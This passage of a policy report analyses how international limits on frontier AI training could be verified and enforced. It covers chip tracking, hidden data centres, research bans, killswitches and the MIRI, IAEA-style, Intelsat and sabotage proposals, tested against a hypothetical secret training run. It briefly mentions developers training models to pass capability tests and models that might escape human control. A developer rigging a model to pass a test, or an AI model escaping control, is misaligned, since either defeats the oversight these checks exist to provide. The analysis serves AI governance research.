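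The scheme can also keep the inspecting state's tests secret. A test of whether a model can explain how to make biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

Part of the system for checking limits on AI development already works. OpenMined, a non-profit, has run a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code before it ran on their private data, and none had to show its data to the others. Harack thinks that similar methods, using security features already present in recent Nvidia chips, would be good enough to check commercial models. He would not rely on them to keep out the United States or China, because nobody designed them for that. The neutral data centre and the more secure hardware still have to be built.

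Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also assumed that the cheat would be a well-resourced state. Their survey for MIRI looked at three tasks:

| Task | Possible now | Needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Chips that prove their location by how quickly they answer distant servers |
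| Show that known chips are not doing a large training run | Physical access and slower connections between groups of chips | Secure devices attached to each chip, and trusted computers for rerunning jobs |
| Check that a developer is testing the right model | Simple versions that run only code both sides have approved | Chips that resist state hackers, and better tests of what models can do |

The slower connections are attractive because inspectors would not need to see any code. A model that answers questions sends out only text, while a model in training must constantly exchange large amounts of data between chips. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with chips outside the group. The groups could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model together. However, at the speed assumed above, a single group would reach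 MIRI's limit in only 226 days, so inspectors would still have to monitor what happened inside each group.

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied would need years of research, but that physical access could often take their place. An early agreement is therefore technically possible, but it would rely on inspectors entering a country's most sensitive buildings, which governments have usually refused to allow.

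### A limit that wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of training operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ a little over four years from now.

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability will shrink much faster than inspectors are likely to improve at finding small sites. About 7,900 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and a site that size is already slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, 880 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and after four years 98 could. Those 98 chips would fit in the container with ordinary air conditioning. Progress may also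 come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about a sevenfold gain by itself.

Some improvements fall outside a training limit. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and Daley points out that this can add new abilities without another training run. MIRI's treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of older models. The treaty could not recall the many powerful models whose weights are already public.

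MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. This ban would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs, because early experiments can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than the computing power of eight H100 chips to develop, and the treaty would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 unmonitored.

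Scher lists 28 methods that might help check limits on AI development. One of the better ones relies on the fact that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at a larger scale. A secret team would therefore want to test its ideas on a big cluster, and most big clusters would be monitored. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large run and allowed only known techniques, the team could not test new ideas on those clusters. But inspectors could not see what it ran on hidden ones, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

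He expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the best means of finding secret projects. If each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 people reports it is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is only 18 per cent. Even the larger figure is probably too high for a closed society, as the long-hidden Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. AI systems may soon do much of this research, and then very few people would need to know about a project.

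A research ban could still be worthwhile if most people obeyed it. Scher guesses that it would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of the previous level, because few investors or scientists would risk prison. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold fall in the computation needed would take about 42 years instead of four. He calls his guess speculative, and research rarely slows in exact proportion to effort. But the calculation shows that how long a training limit stays effective depends heavily on a research ban, which is even harder to check.

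### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that solving one verification problem may worsen another. He imagines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither country has to stop training, but each gets some warning of what the other is doing.

A series of reports on chip use would also show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of chip purchases, they might reveal when a country was preparing a major military project. An inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems could learn from the same data. It therefore offers less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand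 stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Improvements in AI speed up this cycle because the same software can find both violations and secrets.

Harack is more hopeful because he thinks inspection by software can work better than inspection by people. Both sides can read a program line by line and confirm that it will release only one answer, whereas a human inspector can't forget what he sees in a missile factory. If this works, a state could allow much more thorough checks without revealing more.

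Daley accepts that a well-designed program can limit what passes through it. He wants any treaty to require such a program, along with tests of how much information leaks when an inspector asks repeated questions. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, though not in a system under attack by a state. But a program can't control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, and governments would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

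Harack's argument is more convincing for declared data centres, at least if the secure hardware works as he hopes. The cycle Daley fears depends on each new check exposing more, which Harack's method is meant to prevent. But the method proves only what known computers did and can't find an undeclared cluster. The inspecting state would therefore still want searches, interviews and spies, which carry the same risk of exposing more. A treaty with a lower limit would depend on them more.

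Daley also admits that his agreement needs two governments that value warning more than surprise. If one of them expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, it has no reason to give the other any warning, however discreet the equipment is.

### Chips compared with missiles and uranium

Counting chips instead of software makes as much sense as counting missiles instead of warheads. Large clusters of chips, like missile silos and enrichment plants, are expensive, take time to build and use equipment from only a few suppliers. An inspector can also rerun part of a computation to see whether the result is the same, a check that has no equivalent at an enrichment plant.

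A missile silo has only one purpose, but a data centre can switch from legal to illegal work without any change to the building. Daley places AI between missiles and biotechnology in this respect. Small breaches may also matter more than they did in missile treaties, because one successful training run might give a state a decisive lead.

The amount of computing power that AI inspectors would have to look for also falls to a third every year. The nuclear inspectors' threshold has stayed at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so they have had decades to improve their methods for detecting it. The scientists who designed the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban spent twenty years testing it before governments signed the treaty.

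AI inspectors would have to work much faster. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could be monitored remotely with confidence, even if a competent state tried to evade the monitoring. If training methods kept improving at the estimated rate, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 9 to 243 in that time.

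## How proposed AI bodies would decide and enforce

Detecting a forbidden training run achieves little unless someone can stop it before the model is complete. No international forum on AI can do this today, because none has the power to order a government to act.

### The forums that exist

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes evidence but may not prescribe policy, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

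China wants a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly in Shanghai. Xi Jinping told an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025 that the organisation could set rules for governing AI, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States, which has the most advanced AI, has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, so it probably would not join.

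Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that the governments were still setting up the channel.

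Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Global Times gave a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has announced a way to check these promises.

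Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to write an action plan for a stable relationship. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times).

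None of this legally binds anyone to limit AI. The United States and China have announced no limit on AI training, no right of inspection and no penalty.

### A hidden run and six proposals

Suppose the United States and China have both promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. One then gets credible evidence that the other has started a 10²⁶-operation run at an undeclared site with 50,000 H100-equivalents. The accused state denies it. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run passes the limit after 14 hours and ends on day 58. Suppose also that the accuser learns of the run on its first day, so that each proposal gets a fair chance.

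The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Finke works out how an agreement between China and the NATO countries should end.

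Two other proposals do without a treaty. Patell and Guest want the United States to consider assuring its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI.

| Proposal | Members | Who finds a breach | Penalty, and who applies it | How a member leaves |
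|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China at first form the council; other states can join without a vote | The council, by consensus | The council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions; any member may resort to sabotage or force | 12 months' notice, and surrender of its large chip clusters |
| Agency on the IAEA's model | Nearly every state | A board, by majority | Sanctions from the Security Council, subject to the veto | Three months' notice, if it copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
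| US-led allied project | The United States and its allies | Not settled | Loss of access for members; chip controls on outsiders, applied by each government | Not settled |
| Finke's agreement | NATO countries and China | Not settled | Mainly a loss of reputation | Four months' notice, or expiry after five years |
| American restraint | The United States alone | Each rival judges for itself | Loss of reputation, or at worst a preventive attack | A change of policy |
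| Threatened sabotage | Any state able to carry it out | Each rival judges for itself | Cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, by the rival | There is nothing to leave |

### A council of two

Under MIRI's treaty, the accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the accuser was not satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved one, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could therefore arrive on about day 6, with the run only a tenth complete.

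But the council acts by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The accused state could block the inspection and then any finding that it had broken the treaty. Even if it allowed the inspection, each inspector would still need its approval. Other countries could complain but would have no vote.

Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. They also compare their council with the IAEA's Board of Governors, which decides by majority. If the AI treaty used the chemical weapons rule, the accused state could keep inspectors out only by openly breaking the treaty. But each government would have to let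 its rival choose up to 20 sites a year for inspection, which might stop both from signing.

The accused state could also weaken the treaty's staff. The council sets the budget and appoints the director-general for four years, so either government could keep the post empty, as the United States did with the seats of the WTO's appeal judges. In an emergency the director-general can lower the training limit without asking the council, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

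At declared data centres, requiring consent makes cheating harder. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval for any run above the treaty's monitoring level. A government could abuse its veto to delay a competitor's harmless work, but could not use it to get an illegal run approved, which is why the accused state in this example has to hide its chips.

Besides relying on the council, Scher and colleagues would let any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The other members promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep this promise if the other strikes a data centre on its soil. The council is supposed to review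 each attack, but an attacker with a seat on it could block a finding against itself.

The accuser could respond less violently by restarting its own training. With 100,000 chips at declared sites, it could do the same run in 29 days, so it could wait until day 29 and still finish at the same time as the accused state. Scher and colleagues worry that letting states keep their chips would let them dash to superintelligence too quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states got rid of both the chips and the factories. But a state without chips could not quickly respond to a hidden cluster with a training run of its own. Responding that way would also leave the world with two of the models that the treaty exists to prevent.

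### An agency with inspectors

The three OpenAI leaders said their agency should be able to inspect and audit any AI project above a certain size. They did not say how it would vote or what it would do to a state that refused. If it copied the IAEA, a majority of its board could declare a breach over the accused state's objections.

North Korea's case in 1993 gives some idea of how long this could take. On 9 February the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, and on 1 April, 51 days after the request, the IAEA's Board declared it in non-compliance. The Security Council responded on 11 May with a resolution that called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. On the same schedule, the accused state in our example would hear the verdict a week before its run ended and the Security Council's response a month after the run ended. That state would also be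 a permanent member of the Council, so it could veto even a mild response.

A non-proliferation treaty for AI might not cover the accused state. If it exempted the United States and China, as the nuclear treaty exempts the permanent members, the run would be legal. Such a treaty could still slow the spread of dangerous AI to other countries, which both governments might want.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, suggests a way to avoid the Security Council. An international organization would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Each government would apply the penalty under its own laws, so nobody could veto it. But few governments could afford to shut out American or Chinese products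 for long, and a trade ban would do little to stop a model due in 58 days.

### An alliance that leaves the rival out

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, as a precedent for an allied AI project. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with 61 per cent of the vote. Important decisions needed a share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not make an important one alone.

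If an AI project worked like this and the United States was the accused state, its partners could not outvote it. They could refuse to sell it chip-making machines, most of which come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States itself. That would hurt American companies over several years, but the 50,000 chips already at the site would keep running.

If China were the accused state, the project's rules would not apply to it because it would not be a member. The allies could then only restrict its supplies, which the United States is already doing. The Straits Times reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later founded its own satellite organization. An allied project might well give China more reason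 to train powerful models in secret.

### Leaving before the run is over

A state that wanted to train a forbidden model could also withdraw. MIRI's treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other countries could still attack its AI projects after it left. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An accused state that gave notice on day 0 could finish its training run ten months before its withdrawal took effect.

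Finke bases his four-month notice period on a different danger, that a country outside the agreement might begin to catch up. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to leave and resume training before the outsider was ready. But the accused state needs only half that time, because it already has its chips. The notice period would restrain it only if it waited for the period to end.

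Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, partly because he thinks the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is a weak precedent for an agreement without a withdrawal clause, since several members exceeded its limits and Japan ended it on the earliest date it allowed.

Finke wants the whole agreement to last five years. In that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any one government could therefore end it by refusing an extension, although Finke mentions that a smaller group of members might be allowed to decide. He acknowledges that, with a fixed end date,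 developers who expected the limits to lapse could use the last months to prepare for a race.

Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. For that to work in our example, other governments would have to believe the accusation within 58 days. NATO's members took more than four years to endorse the American charge that Russia had broken the INF Treaty.

### Restraint and sabotage

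Under the strategy of restraint that Patell and Guest describe, the United States could train any AI model it liked, as long as it promised not to use the model to threaten other countries' survival. It could ensure that it would lose a lot by breaking that promise, or it could offer what they call "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make such a threat very hard to carry out. Their ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for a model's behaviour.

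A rival that discovered an American run would therefore have no breach to complain about and would have to decide whether to believe the American assurances. Patell and Guest point out that the rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case the assurances would need to hold for only a few years. If China were conducting the secret run, however, American restraint would not protect the United States.

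Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have the accuser act directly. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and if those failed, it could bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nobody can veto sabotage, and the accuser doesn't need to convince anyone else that its evidence is good.

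The accused state's best defence is to hide the site or protect it well, and sabotage usually takes a long time to prepare. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010. It took years to develop, and Iran replaced the machines within months. If a cyberattack failed on day 40, the accuser would have 18 days left to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country on evidence that might be wrong. The threat is believable only if the accuser fears the finished model more than a war. Patell and Guest note that experts differ greatly on how likely a preventive attack is. Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider it most likely.

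Sabotage also requires a clear line that states know not to cross. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object to a bid for dominance, but two governments could easily disagree about whether a particular training run counted as one.

### Letting a rival switch off the chips

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's large clusters, so that either government could shut down the other's chips permanently. Or every new chip could contain a lock that stopped it from working unless several governments kept renewing its licence. Countries could also put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

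Under a licensing system, the accuser would stop renewing the accused state's licences, without having to win a vote or launch an airstrike. As with snapback, the penalty would take effect unless the accuser agreed to prevent it. The accused state could refuse to renew the accuser's licences in return, which would harm both countries, but neither would gain an advantage over the other.

The longer each licence lasted, the more a cheating state could do. With weekly licences, the accused state could complete at most 12 per cent of its run, still about 12 times the legal limit. Licences would have to expire every 14 hours to stop it at the limit. With licences that short, a brief fault in the licensing system could shut down lawful AI services across a whole country.

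The lock would also work only if the hidden chips had it. Chips already sold don't have one, and a state planning to cheat could stockpile them or make its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building its own supply, according to The Straits Times. He thought China was probably many years behind. As it catches up, locks on American chips will give the United States less control over Chinese training.

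In any case, governments have strong reasons to refuse such a lock. Banks, power companies and armies increasingly depend on AI, so a rival that could turn it off might do so at the start of a war, or threaten to in a trade dispute. Criminals or a third country might steal the keys. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip could be tracked or disabled from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that nobody should add them.

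States might find a temporary shutdown easier to accept than a permanent one. A wrongly accused country would be able to use its chips again, so its rival would also be more willing to act on imperfect evidence. Governments could also lock only the chips in the largest training clusters and exempt those used by hospitals and banks. But the accused state could then try to train its model on the unlocked chips.

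### Would the leading states want any of this?

The strongest reason for doubt is that a finished run might give its owner a permanent lead, so the accuser would have to act before day 58 or not at all. Trump seems to think about AI in roughly this way. Frudd reports that he said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence," his administration's term.

Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a country in the lead doesn't open itself up to others, as inspection would require. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. China has called for international rules, but it has not offered to stop training larger models or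 to allow foreign inspections.

Private companies make accusations harder to settle, because an accused government may sincerely deny a training run that a company started without its knowledge. MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction and requires it to report and halt any illegal run it discovers. An honest government could use this rule to correct a breach without admitting bad faith, but a dishonest one could copy the model first and then blame the company.

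The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in January 2026, as Finke notes, that they would prefer slower progress, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Each company has reason to fear losing business to the other, or to a Chinese competitor, if it slowed down alone. A treaty could remove that fear only if it covered all these companies.

Shared danger is the best reason to hope that rival states would comply. If both governments believed that a much more capable model might escape human control, each would see a secret training run as a threat to itself. In the repeated game, cheating would then be worse for each state than complying, and even slow or uncertain punishment would be enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues think that leaders who understood the risk would accept a halt, but concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025. A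 state that feared only its rival's AI would still be tempted to cheat.

The small number of chip suppliers also helps, because governments would need to install locks and tracking in only a few factories. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China tolerates that arrangement, but it might object to one that gave Taiwan a say over an industry as important as chips.

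There are also very few leading states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two governments could therefore begin without waiting for nearly two hundred others to agree, and use that time to bring in the countries most likely to catch up. But in an agreement between two governments, each would be the only one able to punish the other.
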